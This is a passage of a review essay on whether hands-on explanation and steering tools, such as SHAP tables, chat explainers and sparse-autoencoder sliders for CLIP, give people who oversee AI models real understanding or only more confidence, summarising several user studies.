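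So the act of choosing seems to add very little. Clark and Wohl reply that real gamblers choose numbers that already mean something to them, such as family birthdays, but then the belief still comes before the choice. The same could easily happen with a model. An engineer who turns down the "text" component probably picked it because they already suspected it. If they are very sure of it afterwards, some of that certainty may have been there beforehand.

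Repeated action is a more promising suspect. In a typical experiment, people decide again and again whether to press a button, and see whether a light comes on. How much the button matters is the difference between two probabilities:

ΔP = P(light | press) − P(light | no press)

Suppose the light comes on three times out of four whether or not anyone presses the button, so that ΔP is zero. Someone who presses it on 80 of 100 occasions will see the light follow a press about 60 times, and will have only 20 chances to see that it also comes on without one. Clark and Wohl report that people who often act and often see the outcome are more prone to find connections that don't exist. In PsyPost's *An altered perception of illusory control*, a researcher named Griffiths describes work by Fernando Blanco in which believers in the paranormal pressed the button more often than other people, which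 alone could account for their stronger illusions.

Unlike the button-presser, an engineer with an image classifier knows what happens without the intervention, because the classifier gives the same wrong answer whenever nobody interferes. But the engineer doesn't know how often turning down some *other* component would also have fixed the answer. A person steering a chatbot may lack both comparisons, since many chatbots answer the same question differently from one run to the next.

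### Letting people adjust an algorithm

Control can change what people think of a system even when they learn nothing about how it works. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked 288 people to estimate how twenty high-school students had ranked on a maths test, using nine facts about each student. Participants could get help from a statistical model, whose estimates they knew were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Some had to accept all of the model's estimates or none, while others could accept them and then adjust each one by up to ten percentiles.

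People who could adjust a model's estimates were considerably more likely to use the model, and their own estimates were more accurate as a result. In a second study, how far they could move the estimates made little difference. In a third, people who could adjust the estimates rated the model's performance higher than those who couldn't.

Dietvorst and colleagues measured people's choices, satisfaction and opinions of the model, along with the accuracy of their estimates. They didn't test whether anyone understood why the model ranked one student above another, and the adjustments gave people no way to find out. Yet people thought better of the model when they could make adjustments. That was good in this case, because people had been too reluctant to use the model. But the same small amount of control might improve people's opinion of a bad model just as much, and an overseer would then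 be more willing to approve it when it ought to fail. Tinkering could raise trust in this way even if nobody believed they understood the model better.

### What people learn by intervening

In the experiments so far, people learned rather little by acting on a system, but mostly because there was nothing to discover. A fair lottery, for example, has no winning strategy to find. Experiments on causal learning give people a system with a hidden structure and test whether they can work it out, which is much closer to what an engineer does.

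If two components of a model tend to be active together, the first may drive the second, the second may drive the first, or something else may drive both. Watching them often can't show which, because all three can produce the same pattern. If a person switches off the first component and the second becomes inactive, but switching off the second doesn't affect the first, they can conclude that the first drives the second. No hidden third cause could have switched off the first component, because the person did it themselves.

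Steyvers, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2003), in *Inferring causal networks from observations and interventions*, found that people could work out some structures by observation alone but did substantially better once they could intervene and see what happened. David Lagnado and Steven Sloman (2004) studied systems in which one thing affects a second, which affects a third, and again people who intervened picked the right structure more often than people who only observed. This advantage remained when Lagnado and Sloman ruled out the possibility that interveners had simply received better information.

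The researchers concluded that people who intervened used timing as a clue, assuming that whatever changed after they acted was a result of their action. This rule works well when little else in the system is changing. It is less helpful when someone turns down one component of a model and sees only the final answer change, because the component may have affected the answer directly or through many others.

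Choosing one's own tests can also help. Doug Markant and Todd Gureckis (2014) had people learn to sort objects into two categories. Some chose which objects to learn about, and others saw the objects a chooser had picked, in the same order. When the rule depended on a single property, such as size, the choosers learned it better. Markant and Gureckis suggest that choosers could pick objects that settled their own current doubts, while watchers saw objects that settled someone else's. But choosing gave no such advantage when the rule combined two properties, and a large model's failures are likely to depend on many more.

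### Tests that cannot fail

People also tend to test a guess with examples they expect to fit it. In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told 29 students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule, and asked them to discover it by proposing other sets of three. Many guessed something like "numbers going up in twos" and tried 8, 10, 12, then 20, 22, 24. Each set fitted, but the rule was any three numbers in increasing order, and only six students got it right the first time they announced an answer. The others could have discovered their mistake by trying 1, 2, 3, which they would have expected to fail.

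Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha (1987) explained Wason's result by a positive test strategy, rather than mere stubbornness. People using this strategy test cases that should work if their hypothesis is right. This is often sensible, but whether it can prove a hypothesis wrong depends on how the hypothesis differs from the truth. Let *H* be the cases that a person thinks fit the rule, and *T* the cases that really do. A positive test takes a case from *H*, so it can fail only if some part of *H* lies outside *T*. If *H* lies wholly inside *T*, every positive test will succeed, however many the person runs.

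Suppose the engineer believes that the classifier goes wrong on photographs with writing in them. If that belief is too broad, because the classifier classifies most photographs of street signs correctly, testing a few more photographs with writing will show it. But if the belief is too narrow, because the classifier also goes wrong on logos and patterned fabric, no photograph with writing will reveal this. Positive tests are therefore bad at finding what is usually the more dangerous mistake for an overseer, since a belief that is too narrow leaves them confident about the cases where the model will fail unexpectedly.

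A little arithmetic shows how little a success can be worth. Say the engineer gives even odds that the text component caused an error, and that if it did, turning it down is certain to fix the answer. If it didn't, the answer might still change with some probability *f*, perhaps because the classifier was nearly undecided between two answers. After *n* independent successes, the probability that the engineer is right is

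1 / (1 + *fⁿ*)

A success looks the same on the screen whatever *f* is, but it is weaker evidence when *f* is higher. If *f* is 0.1, one success raises the engineer's chance of being right from 50 to 91 per cent. If *f* is 0.9, one success raises it to only 53 per cent, and five to 63. If *f* is 1, the test could never have failed, and the chance stays at 50 per cent however many successes there are.

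The habit carries over from number puzzles to interventions. Anna Coenen, Bob Rehder and Todd Gureckis (2015) let people intervene on small causal systems and found that they mixed tests that separate rival hypotheses with tests that would only confirm the one they had in mind. People relied less on confirming tests after discovering that these hurt their performance, and more when they were short of time. An overseer facing a release date is often short of time and may not learn for months that an approval was a mistake.

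### Predictions for tinkering

Together, these experiments suggest that instant feedback should make people who tinker with a model surer of what a component does. It may also make them more accurate about the input in front of them, because a quick result is easier to connect with the action that caused it. It shouldn't make them much better at predicting the model's behaviour on new inputs, though they may well feel that they've improved.

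Smooth controls should raise confidence without raising accuracy. Suppose one group of engineers used a slider, another typed the same values into a script, and both saw the same results. The slider group should feel that they understood the model better but do no better on a test. Using the script probably wouldn't make anyone reason more carefully, since the finding that hard-to-read fonts improve reasoning failed to replicate. Removing the labels might lower confidence more than removing the slider.

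Self-chosen tests should also raise confidence, because people who choose their own tests and when to stop see more successes. Their confidence should rise with the number of successes they see, whether or not the tests could have failed. A feeling of control is probably not the reason, since the finding that choosing produces one has mostly failed to replicate.

Accuracy should depend on which tests the engineers run. Suppose half of them test only photographs on which they expect the slider to fix the answer. The other half run the same number of tests, but must include photographs on which they expect it to do nothing, and must sometimes turn down a component they don't suspect. The second group should better predict which new photographs the classifier will get wrong, and may well be less confident. If the first group did just as well, that would be strong evidence against this account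 of how tinkering misleads people.

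## Explanation tools for simple classifiers: does interaction add understanding or only confidence?

Much of the research on whether explanations mislead people uses tools that show a model's inputs and outputs but not its activations. Someone might change a loan applicant's credit history and see whether the predicted risk of default goes up. They aren't tinkering with the model's internals, because they change only the input, but they are in much the same position as the engineer with the slider. They change one thing in one case, see the result at once, and then have to judge how the model treats cases they haven't seen. The models are also small enough that researchers know the right answers and can test what people have learned.

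Without a test of understanding, the results are hard to interpret, because ratings rise easily. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) reports that adding a language model's written explanations to charts raised 128 people's ratings of their own understanding by 0.35 points and of their trust by 0.26. *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025) reports that people who could interact with an explanation rated their understanding and trust higher than people who saw a fixed one.

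### Changing an applicant's test scores

Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2019) compared acting with watching most directly, in *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*. They trained a model to sort applicants to a master's programme into four categories, from strong reject to strong accept, using fifteen attributes such as test scores. They randomly assigned 199 online workers to one of five web pages. Two pages let people change an applicant's attributes and see whether the decision changed, and two only let them browse a fixed set of applicants. One page of each kind also had a bar showing how much each attribute contributed to the decision. The fifth page, for the comparison group, only listed the attributes.

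Everyone rated how well they understood the algorithm on a seven-point scale and answered twelve questions with right answers. One asked whether raising an applicant's verbal score or quantitative score from 150 to 165 would help more. Three questions concerned attributes whose names the researchers had hidden, so that people couldn't answer from common sense. The comparison group got about 4.6 questions right and rated their understanding at 4.7. The other groups did better by these amounts:

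| Page | Extra correct answers (of 12) | Extra felt understanding (7-point scale) | Extra minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjustable, with bar | 2.87 | 0.69 | 7.1 |
| Adjustable, no bar | 2.31 | 0.64 | 5.2 |
| Fixed, with bar | 1.34 | 0.30 | 2.7 |
| Fixed, no bar | 0.55 | 0.28 | 1.1 |

People who could change the attributes answered about two more questions correctly than people who browsed, and rated their own understanding about half a point higher. The two scales can't be compared directly, but the type of page accounted for about 21 per cent of the variation in test scores and only 3 per cent of the variation in ratings. If interaction had mainly made people confident, it should have accounted for more of the variation in ratings than in test scores. Trust in the algorithm didn't change, partly because some people disliked the idea of a computer deciding on admissions, however well they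 understood the algorithm.

The bar added about one correct answer but didn't reliably raise ratings. Cheng and colleagues suspect the bar showed people how complicated the algorithm was. This is mildly encouraging for tools that expose a model's internals, although a bar that adds up fifteen numbers is much easier to read than a list of 1,600 activations.

People who described themselves as more technically literate felt they understood the algorithm better, but they didn't score higher on the test. Those with a degree did score higher, though they didn't feel they understood it better. An organisation that chose overseers by how well they felt they understood a model might therefore not get the people who understood it best.

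It is unclear what the test measured. Cheng and colleagues describe the time people spent "using the explanation interfaces to answer quiz questions", which suggests that the page stayed open during the test. If it did, people with an adjustable page could have entered the applicant described in the question and read off the answer. They would then have shown that they could use the tool, but perhaps not that they had learned much about the algorithm. The extra minutes they spent could have gone to looking up answers or to learning how the algorithm worked.

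The model was also unusually easy to learn by experiment. It was linear, meaning that it multiplied each attribute by a fixed weight and added up the results:

score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₁₅*x*₁₅

Raising one attribute by a given amount therefore moves the score by the same amount for every applicant, so someone who learns the effect on one applicant's score knows it for all of them. The decision, however, changes only when the score crosses a line between categories. The effect of turning down a component in a neural network can vary, because it depends on what the other components are doing. Similarly, in Markant and Gureckis's experiment, people who chose their own examples learned better only when the rule depended on a single property.

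### Simple scores for a complicated model

The most widely used explanation tool in these studies is SHAP, which gives each input feature a score for how far it pushed one prediction up or down. ("Feature" here means an input, such as income, and not a direction in a model's activations.) The scores add up to the prediction:

prediction = base value + *φ*₁ + *φ*₂ + … + *φ*ₙ

The base value is the average outcome, and each *φ* is one feature's score. The scores come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a fair way to divide a joint payoff among players. To score a feature, the method takes the different sets of other features it could join, works out how much the prediction changes when it joins each one, and averages those changes. With two features, A and B, the score for A is

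*φ*(A) = ½ [*v*(A) − *v*(neither)] + ½ [*v*(A and B) − *v*(B)]

where *v* is the prediction when the method takes only those features into account.

Suppose the average risk of default is 32 per cent. The estimate stays at 32 if we know only that an applicant is self-employed, or only that they live in the countryside, but rises to 72 if we know both. The formula gives each feature half of the 40-point rise, so the screen shows a score of +20 for "self-employed". A user could easily mistake this for the amount self-employment adds to anyone's risk, when for an applicant in a city it may add nothing or even lower the risk. The scores are correct for this applicant, but they don't show that the two features matter only in combination.

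Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, tested how people interpret such scores. Participants played private lenders on a fictional platform. They saw a table of sixteen loan requests, each with a predicted risk of default and shading that showed which entries raised or lowered it. In one row, having three or more dependents lowered the predicted risk by 7 percentage points. The predictions came from a random forest, which combined the votes of 100 decision trees. In such a model, the same entry can affect the prediction quite differently for different applicants. Participants could call up another sixteen requests, or invent an applicant and change one entry at a time to see what the model predicted.

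Forty people, recruited through a university mailing list, took part by video call with a moderator. Another 107 took part alone through a crowdsourcing site. The crowd workers first spent about five minutes with the predictions but no explanations. Both groups then explored the SHAP table, wrote 50 to 100 words on how the model worked, answered eight questions about its predictions, and saw their answers beside the model's. After each stage they rated their understanding from 1 to 7, where 4 meant knowing which features mattered more than others and 7 meant knowing how they interacted.

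| Average rating after… | With a moderator (40) | Crowd workers (107) |
|---|---|---|
| seeing predictions only | – | 4.33 |
| exploring the SHAP table | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| writing an explanation | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| answering eight questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

People with a moderator got 2.85 of the eight questions right on average, and the crowd workers got 2.66. Guessing would have given 1.86. Both groups had learned something, but not much for people who rated themselves a little above the middle of the scale.

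Chromik and colleagues conclude that people fell for the illusion of explanatory depth. The moderated group's results fit that conclusion fairly well, since their ratings fell by 0.65 points once they tried to write an explanation. The crowd workers' ratings fell by only 0.14 at that stage, about what Meyers and colleagues found in people who copied out a description of a bedroom. The crowd workers' ratings dropped sharply only when they saw their marks. Anyone told they got three out of eight questions right will feel less sure, so that drop shows that they had expected to do better, but not that explaining had exposed a gap in their understanding.

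It is also unclear how much of the confidence came from the tool. The crowd workers rated themselves at 4.33 before they had seen any explanations, and that rose by only 0.42 after they explored the table. Some of the increase may have come from spending longer with the predictions. Everyone who took the test had already used the table, so the experiment can't show whether the table taught them anything.

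The crowd workers are probably a better guide to how people behave when no one is watching. They explored for 3.8 minutes on average, compared with 9.8 in the moderated group. Their answers were further from the model's, but they were more confident in them. Someone who got five of the eight right without a moderator would still tend to lower their rating afterwards. The two groups came from different populations, so the moderator may not explain all of these differences, but they are a reason to worry about an overseer who spends only four minutes with a tool.

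### From one applicant to all of them

Six of the moderated participants thought aloud, and their remarks show how they generalized from single cases. They scanned the shading for oddities, copied an odd applicant into the tool and changed one entry at a time. One soon concluded that credit history affected the prediction regardless of the other features, then called up more applicants and found a counterexample. Another worked out that self-employed people in rural areas were high-risk but missed that gender mattered too. Some assumed that each extra dependent would always push the risk in the same direction, and called the model illogical when this turned out to be false.

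All six realised that the features interacted, but they often misjudged how much. Some said they couldn't tell whether an odd case revealed a general rule or was just an exception. The engineer with the misread photograph had the same problem. The six understood the explanation of each applicant well enough, and their experiments corrected some of their mistakes, but they had no way of knowing how widely a finding about one applicant applied to others.

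Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024) measured this kind of overreach directly in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*. They showed 200 people in Britain, most with little or no knowledge of machine learning, four kinds of explanation for models that predicted the risk of a chronic disease. These were a bar chart of each feature's overall importance, a plot of how one patient's prediction would change as two features varied, a sentence giving the smallest change that would flip the prediction, and the model itself, shown as a tree or an equation. Participants could read the explanations but not experiment with them.

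For each explanation, participants judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer". The explanation gave enough information to judge only one of them. The bar chart, for example, showed which measurements mattered most to the model but not whether a higher value raised or lowered the predicted risk. The right answer was therefore "cannot infer" for the claim that increasing someone's body mass index and insulin would raise their predicted risk.

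People judged the settled statement correctly 85 per cent of the time with the two-feature plot, 68 per cent with the bar chart, 53 per cent with the sentence and 50 per cent with the model itself. They did far worse on the open statements, where the best result, 39 per cent with the sentence, was only slightly better than picking one of the three answers at random. The plot and the bar chart were the easiest explanations to read, but they were also among the most likely to mislead people.

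The researchers had picked the plot's two features at random from those the model used. Yet many people accepted that these were the most influential of all seven, apparently because they were the ones shown. An engineer who sees that a slider for the "text" component works could easily make the same mistake and assume that whatever the tool doesn't show matters less.

Participants also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. On the settled statements, people who were right were more confident than people who were wrong. On the open statements, people who read too much into the bar chart or the model itself were significantly more confident than those who saw its limits. The difference wasn't significant for the other two explanations. Confidence that is higher when people are wrong has negative resolution, which is worse for an overseer than no resolution.

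The design may exaggerate this, because someone who answers "cannot infer" and then gives a confidence of 55 may be reporting doubt about the statement rather than about the answer. People may also have answered from what they knew about health, although the question asked them to go by the explanation. Still, they were about six points less confident overall on the open statements than on the settled ones, so they seem to have sensed a difference without working out what it was.

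Telling people what an explanation leaves out is an obvious remedy. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) compares a plain notice of an explanation's scope with a chat assistant that gives the same warning and then points users to information that answers their question. People found the assistant more useful. For explanations that score individual inputs, they were also more satisfied with the amount of detail than people who saw only the notice. The notice alone may have made the gaps more obvious, which is a drawback for a designer who wants good ratings but may be what an overseer needs.

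### Asking a chatbot about a loan

A chat interface lets people ask for the information they lack, so it might correct misreadings. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 306 people. Each person decided alone whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy, and could change each decision after seeing an AI's advice. One group got the advice with no explanation. A second had a dashboard with five explanation tools, including SHAP scores and a page for changing the applicant's details. The other three groups used the same tools through a chat window. One chat followed a script, one followed a script that also compared the explanations with the person's own reasons, and one ran on GPT-4 and accepted any question.

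The AI was right on 70 per cent of the cases. The most important cases for an overseer are those where a person's first answer differed from the AI's. The last two columns show how often people switched to the AI's answer when it was right and they were wrong, and how often they kept their own answer when they were right and the AI was wrong.

| Group | Final accuracy | Agreed with the AI | Switched when the AI was right | Held firm when the AI was wrong |
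|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 62% | 74% | 35% | 57% |
| Dashboard | 65% | 86% | 50% | 29% |
| Scripted chat | 67% | 89% | 60% | 23% |
| Scripted chat with comparison | 64% | 85% | 52% | 26% |
| GPT-4 chat | 63% | 89% | 48% | 11% |

All four explanation groups gave up correct answers far more often than the group with advice alone, and the GPT-4 group did so most. Only the scripted chat helped people take good advice significantly more often. Final accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups, because accepting bad advice partly offset the gains from accepting good advice. Someone who accepted all the advice would have scored 70 per cent, higher than any group's average. Relying more on the AI was therefore not foolish for a lender in a hurry, but an overseer's job is to notice the three cases in ten where the AI is wrong.

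He and colleagues write in their abstract that the chat interface can improve people's understanding compared with the dashboard, but their results did not support that hypothesis. Ratings of understanding didn't differ significantly between the dashboard and the scripted chats, and the GPT-4 group did worse than the other explanation groups on the one objective measure. But that measure compared the SHAP ranking with the three features people said had most influenced their *own* decision, so someone who knew exactly what the AI relied on, and thought it was wrong, would score low.

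Trust rose on only one of three scales, the one for how understandable and predictable people found the system, and there too the dashboard and the chats scored about the same. This scale roughly measures how well people feel they understand the system. So explanations probably made people feel they understood the AI better, while making them worse at sticking with their own correct answers.

He et al. suggest the illusion of explanatory depth as the likely cause, but they didn't measure it, since nobody in the experiment had to explain how the AI worked and then rate their understanding again. The researchers point out that people who reported more understanding and trust also over-relied more, but people who are inclined to trust things may do all three. If an illusion of understanding caused the over-reliance, the GPT-4 group should have found the system the most understandable. They tended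 to rate it lower than the other explanation groups did, although not significantly, which counts against the researchers' explanation. Fluent text may have persuaded the GPT-4 group to go along with the AI without making them feel they understood it. They may also have been tired, since they took 62 minutes on average, against 22 for people who saw only the advice.

*Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues, May 2026) describes a smaller experiment that comes closer to the overseer's task. The researchers deliberately trained a poor model of hourly bicycle rentals by giving it too little data, and it made implausible errors such as predicting more riders in high winds. Forty-two people whose jobs involved making decisions practised on sixteen cases, with charts of how each feature affected the prediction and feedback on the true numbers. Half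 could also question a chatbot, while the others had a fixed list of questions and answers. All participants then made predictions without help, answered questions about how the model worked, and identified the conditions in which it went badly wrong, a direct test of whether they knew the model boundary.

The chatbot made no detectable difference to any of the three. People who had it answered 50 per cent of the questions about the model correctly, against 47 per cent for the others, and found 34 per cent of its weak spots, against 31. Guessing would have given 20 and 17 per cent. Kruschel and colleagues doubt that a larger sample would change this, but the study had about 21 people in each group, so it could reliably have detected only a large effect, of around 0.9 standard deviations. Participants didn't use either kind of help much.

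People in both groups predicted rentals better than the model did, with an average error of 99 bicycles compared with the model's 121, but they missed two thirds of its weak spots. They may have corrected the model using their own sense of when people cycle, or learned rules of thumb from the feedback. Either way, doing well on a task alongside a model is poor evidence that someone knows where the model fails.

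### Do professionals do better?

Most of these participants were laypeople. *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) reports on eleven data scientists, who might be expected to know better. They worked at a large technology company and explored a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. Each had a tutorial, a notebook for running their own analyses, and one of two tools, SHAP or a model that draws a separate curve for each input and adds them up. The researchers had built six common problems into the exercise. For example, they had changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, which made predicted income jump at that age.

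On average, the data scientists noticed 2.5 of the six problems, even though any sign of suspicion or confusion counted as noticing. They rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7 on average. Only four of the eleven noticed anything wrong with the age of 38. One who saw the jump wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it". Another tested it by comparing averages in the data, found that they agreed with SHAP, and rated their confidence at 7. But this was another test that couldn't fail, because it used the same faulty data as the tool.

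Some of the data scientists trusted the tools because other people did. One reasoned that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right". Sloman and Rabb found something similar when they told people that scientists already understood a phenomenon.

Kaur and colleagues followed this with a survey of 197 people with machine-learning experience, who saw charts and ready-made analyses but couldn't explore for themselves. For about half, the researchers had shuffled the names on the charts so that the least important inputs appeared the most important. This group was less confident than the others that the model was reasonable, so they weren't accepting just any chart. But they were no less confident that they understood the charts or that the explanations made sense. Despite a tutorial, fewer than 6 per cent of all respondents could accurately describe what the scores on any of the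 charts meant. About two thirds still rated the model as more ready than not for use.

People who had worked with machine learning for longer read the charts more accurately, had less confidence in the model and were less willing to deploy it. People who were surer that they understood the charts also tended to read them better, with a correlation of 0.49, so their confidence was somewhat informative. Nobody did the exercise without a tool, so the results can't show that the tools made anyone more credulous. Without them, the data scientists might have found even fewer of the problems.

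But experience did not guarantee that respondents would notice problems. One with two months of experience worried about the jump in the late thirties, because people in that group would soon grow older and the model did not account for this. Another, with four years of experience, saw no warning signs in a chart whose labels the researchers had scrambled, and took the explanations as confirmation.

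## Engineers correcting an image classifier by steering it

The data scientists who overlooked most of the planted problems could study charts and data but couldn't change anything inside the model. Labarta and colleagues interviewed eight machine-learning researchers and engineers who could, including the engineer who called a corrected answer "a proof for the hypothesis". The participants worked on anything from image generation to climate models, and seven had never steered a model before. Labarta and colleagues' poster describes the interviews as the first user study of how practitioners reason while steering. The participants didn't have to approve or reject a model, but they had much of the technical background that an overseer would need.

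### A ranked list and a slider

The participants debugged CLIP, a model that classifies photographs. It converts a photograph and a set of written labels into lists of numbers, one list for each, then picks the label whose numbers best match the photograph's. Because CLIP learned from pictures paired with text, words in a photograph can affect its answer more than the object does. For example, it may classify a banana with "zebra" written beside it as a zebra.

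SemanticLens divides the work into four steps. The user first picks a photograph and sees CLIP's answer. The user then sees a table of the components that contributed most to that answer, each with a label and the images that activate it most strongly. Next, the user hypothesizes which component is responsible, and finally tests this by moving that component's slider and running CLIP again.

The components come from a sparse autoencoder, following a method from the same laboratory. In *From What to How*, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders with 30,000 components on several versions of CLIP. They assessed how interpretable the components were in one version, and most were hard to interpret because the images that activated them most strongly didn't look alike. Components that became very active were usually clearer. This helps someone reading the table, because strongly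 active components tend to make large contributions.

The table ranks components by an attribution score:

*R* = *a* × (∂*y* / ∂*a*)

Here *a* is the component's strength, *y* is CLIP's score for an answer, and the fraction is how fast *y* rises as the component gets stronger. If a component has a strength of 3 and each extra unit adds 2 points to the score for "zebra", its *R* is 6 points. Dreyer and colleagues use *R* as a quick estimate of how far the score would fall if someone switched the component off.

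Setting the slider to −1 switches a component off, and setting it to +1 doubles the component's strength. On one photograph of a doctor that CLIP labelled "nurse", a component called "woman" had a strength of 3.3, so the slider could set it anywhere from 0 to 6.6. A component with a strength of zero stays at zero wherever the slider is, so engineers can't use the slider to see what an inactive component would do if it were active. The change applies only to the photograph on the screen and doesn't alter CLIP's weights, the fixed numbers it learned in training.

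### Everyone succeeded

Each session lasted about forty minutes, and participants thought aloud as they worked. The first task had two photographs in which writing misled CLIP. The second had two in which CLIP gave a woman a lower-status job than it gave a man in the same role, such as nurse instead of doctor. The correct label appeared beside each photograph. In both tasks, participants first explored the table without sliders until they began to form a hypothesis or stopped making progress, and then the researchers turned the sliders on.

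| | Misleading text | Gender bias |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised the problem | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Identified the component responsible | 6 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Corrected the answer | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Average number of attempts | 2.1 | 1.5 |

People needed fewer attempts at the second task, but this may only reflect practice, because everyone did the tasks in the same order. Most also found the second task easier.

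Seven participants corrected CLIP by switching off components they suspected. Only two, including one of those seven, strengthened a component that supported the right answer. Labarta and colleagues suspect that the table encouraged switching components off, because it ranked them by how much they contributed to the wrong answer. Switching a component off tests whether the error depended on it, while strengthening one tests whether it is enough to produce a different answer.

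### Correct answers without explanations

One participant, P7, didn't recognise that the writing was the problem in the first task and didn't identify the component responsible. P7 moved some sliders, looked at the result and tried again. On the fourth attempt CLIP gave the right answer.

Labarta and colleagues take this as a sign that steering can help people discover things even without a starting hypothesis. That may be right, but P7 found a setting that worked without learning why it worked, and so would have had little basis for predicting which other photographs CLIP would get wrong. Trying several sliders also makes a lucky success more likely. If each irrelevant slider had a 30 per cent chance of correcting the answer anyway, four independent tries would succeed at least once about 76 per cent of the time.

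P2 did recognise the problem with the text, but worked around it by strengthening components related to bananas and cities until CLIP predicted "banana" and "Berlin". Strengthening "banana" components makes the answer "banana" more likely whatever caused the original mistake, so the success gives almost no evidence about the cause. The method also requires knowing the right answer beforehand, and an overseer often won't know it for the inputs a model receives after release.

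P8, the engineer who spoke of proof, did much better than either of them on the text task. P8 formed a hypothesis before touching the slider and corrected the answer on the first attempt. This is real evidence that the component pushed CLIP towards the wrong answer.

Even so, P8's test was easier to pass than it looked. Components near the top of the table are those the tool estimates would lower the wrong answer's score if removed, so switching one off mostly checks that estimate. The test could have failed, because the estimate assumes that the effect stays constant as the component is reduced to zero, and because the wrong answer might have stayed ahead despite its lower score. But it hardly tested whether the component responds to text, since a mislabeled component with the same attribution score would have passed too. To test the label, P8 could have covered up the word and checked whether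 the component became inactive.

In the second task, P8 corrected the gender error in two attempts without identifying the component responsible. P8 had shown the clearest causal reasoning in the first task but had no full explanation in the second, and the screen showed a corrected answer both times. The participant hadn't identified the component in three of the sixteen successes, counting each person's result on each task separately.

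P8 was also the only participant who understood what the slider did. Four others thought it adjusted the model's weights, one thought it fine-tuned the model (trained it a little further), and one thought it made some kind of contrast between concepts. Weights apply to every input, so someone who believes they have changed the weights might reasonably conclude that they have repaired CLIP, when they have only altered one calculation on one photograph. The paper doesn't report whether anyone drew that conclusion, but it does show that people can use the control successfully while misunderstanding it.

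### Were they overconfident?

Much of what the participants said suggests they weren't overconfident. Five of the eight, including P6 and P8, pointed out limits to their causal claims without being asked. P6 wondered whether the components were independent. P5 called the link between the slider and the answer "a correlation", which was too modest, since P5 had moved the slider and watched the answer change.

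Three participants said their trust depended on wider testing. P2 wanted results on a full test set, and P5 said that medical use "would be too uncertain for me". When the interviewers asked about risks, seven participants named at least one. P8 suggested adding a score that shows how a change affects the whole model, so that users could ask, "is fixing this behavior locally worth the global effects?"

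Labarta and colleagues conclude that steering "enabled calibrated reasoning rather than inappropriately inflated causal confidence". They found that six of the eight participants came to base their trust on how CLIP responded to steering. Before they had sliders, the two participants who expressed strong trust based it on how plausible the explanations seemed. P4, for example, first trusted the explanations because they were consistent with the photograph and the prediction, and later valued being able to check a hypothesis directly.

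That is a better reason for trust, but it doesn't show that anyone was well calibrated. The researchers asked about confidence after each phase, but the paper reports remarks and counts of themes instead of confidence ratings. Nobody had to predict CLIP's answers on new photographs, so there was no record of right and wrong judgments to compare with anyone's confidence. Caution can be misplaced too, as P5's remark about correlation shows. An overseer also can't work out which photographs to check from a general worry that components might not be independent.

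The tasks were also too easy to reveal much overconfidence. Anyone could see the writing on the photographs, and P5 guessed that the text was responsible before the sliders were available. P3 asked for a problem that they "genuinely could not figure out" alone. Every participant eventually corrected both errors, so nobody finished with a confident hypothesis that the tool did not support. On a subtler problem, such as a classifier that relies on background texture, some participants might have settled on the wrong component.

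It is also unclear whether the sliders made anyone cautious. Participants always inspected before steering, so they had spent longer with the tool and answered more questions by the time they voiced their doubts. No comparison group kept inspecting without sliders. Machine-learning researchers may raise the same doubts about any method, especially with an interviewer listening. In the loan experiment by Chromik and colleagues, the group with a moderator was also the less confident one. Some of the researchers who judged which remarks counted as cautious had also built the tool.

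Labarta and colleagues acknowledge the fixed order, the small sample and the obvious errors, and say they can't attribute the changes in reasoning to steering alone. The interviews are still decent evidence that trained people can steer a model and remain careful about what they claim. This counts against the idea that moving a slider is enough to make everyone overconfident. But careful remarks are easy to make in an interview, and an engineer under pressure to release a model might not act on them.

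### From one photograph to the rest

The text task drew on a weakness documented in *SCAM* (2025), a collection of 1,162 photographs of everyday objects with misleading words handwritten on sticky notes, covering 660 objects and 206 words. Interview participants saw two examples of misleading text. SemanticLens showed several components for those examples, including ones labelled 'letter "z"' and 'letter "a"'. If the labels are right, switching off "z" could stop CLIP from recognizing a zebra without changing how it responds to a note that reads "tiger".

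Researchers trying to remove this weakness altogether have had to change far more than one component. In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) switched off 495 of 49,152 features in a CLIP model of the same size as the one in the text task. Its accuracy on three collections of photographs with misleading text rose from 66 to 72 per cent, from 63 to 67 per cent, and from 54 to 79 per cent. CLIP still got between a fifth and a third of the photographs wrong, although it might have missed some of those even without the writing. The improvement also varied so much that success on one collection was a poor guide to success on another, and success on a single photograph should be an even poorer guide.

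A fix can also cause errors that go unnoticed because nobody tests for them. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) switched off some of CLIP's attention heads, the parts that carry information from one area of a picture to another. In the smallest model, they switched off 8 of 144 heads, choosing those that attended most to text. Accuracy rose from 46.9 to 66.8 per cent on photographs with misleading words, and from 74.4 to 75.0 per cent on the same kind of photographs without the words. An engineer who ran only these two tests would have found no harm, but accuracy on a test of reading printed words fell from 55.5 to 25.0 per cent.

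Hufe and colleagues expected this, and warn against using the altered models where reading matters. They also tried a much simpler method, finding and blurring any writing in a photograph before CLIP processed the image. That brought accuracy to 68.5 per cent, slightly better than removing the heads. It prevented errors without anyone needing to know how CLIP works inside, just as P7 didn't need to know the cause of an error to correct it.

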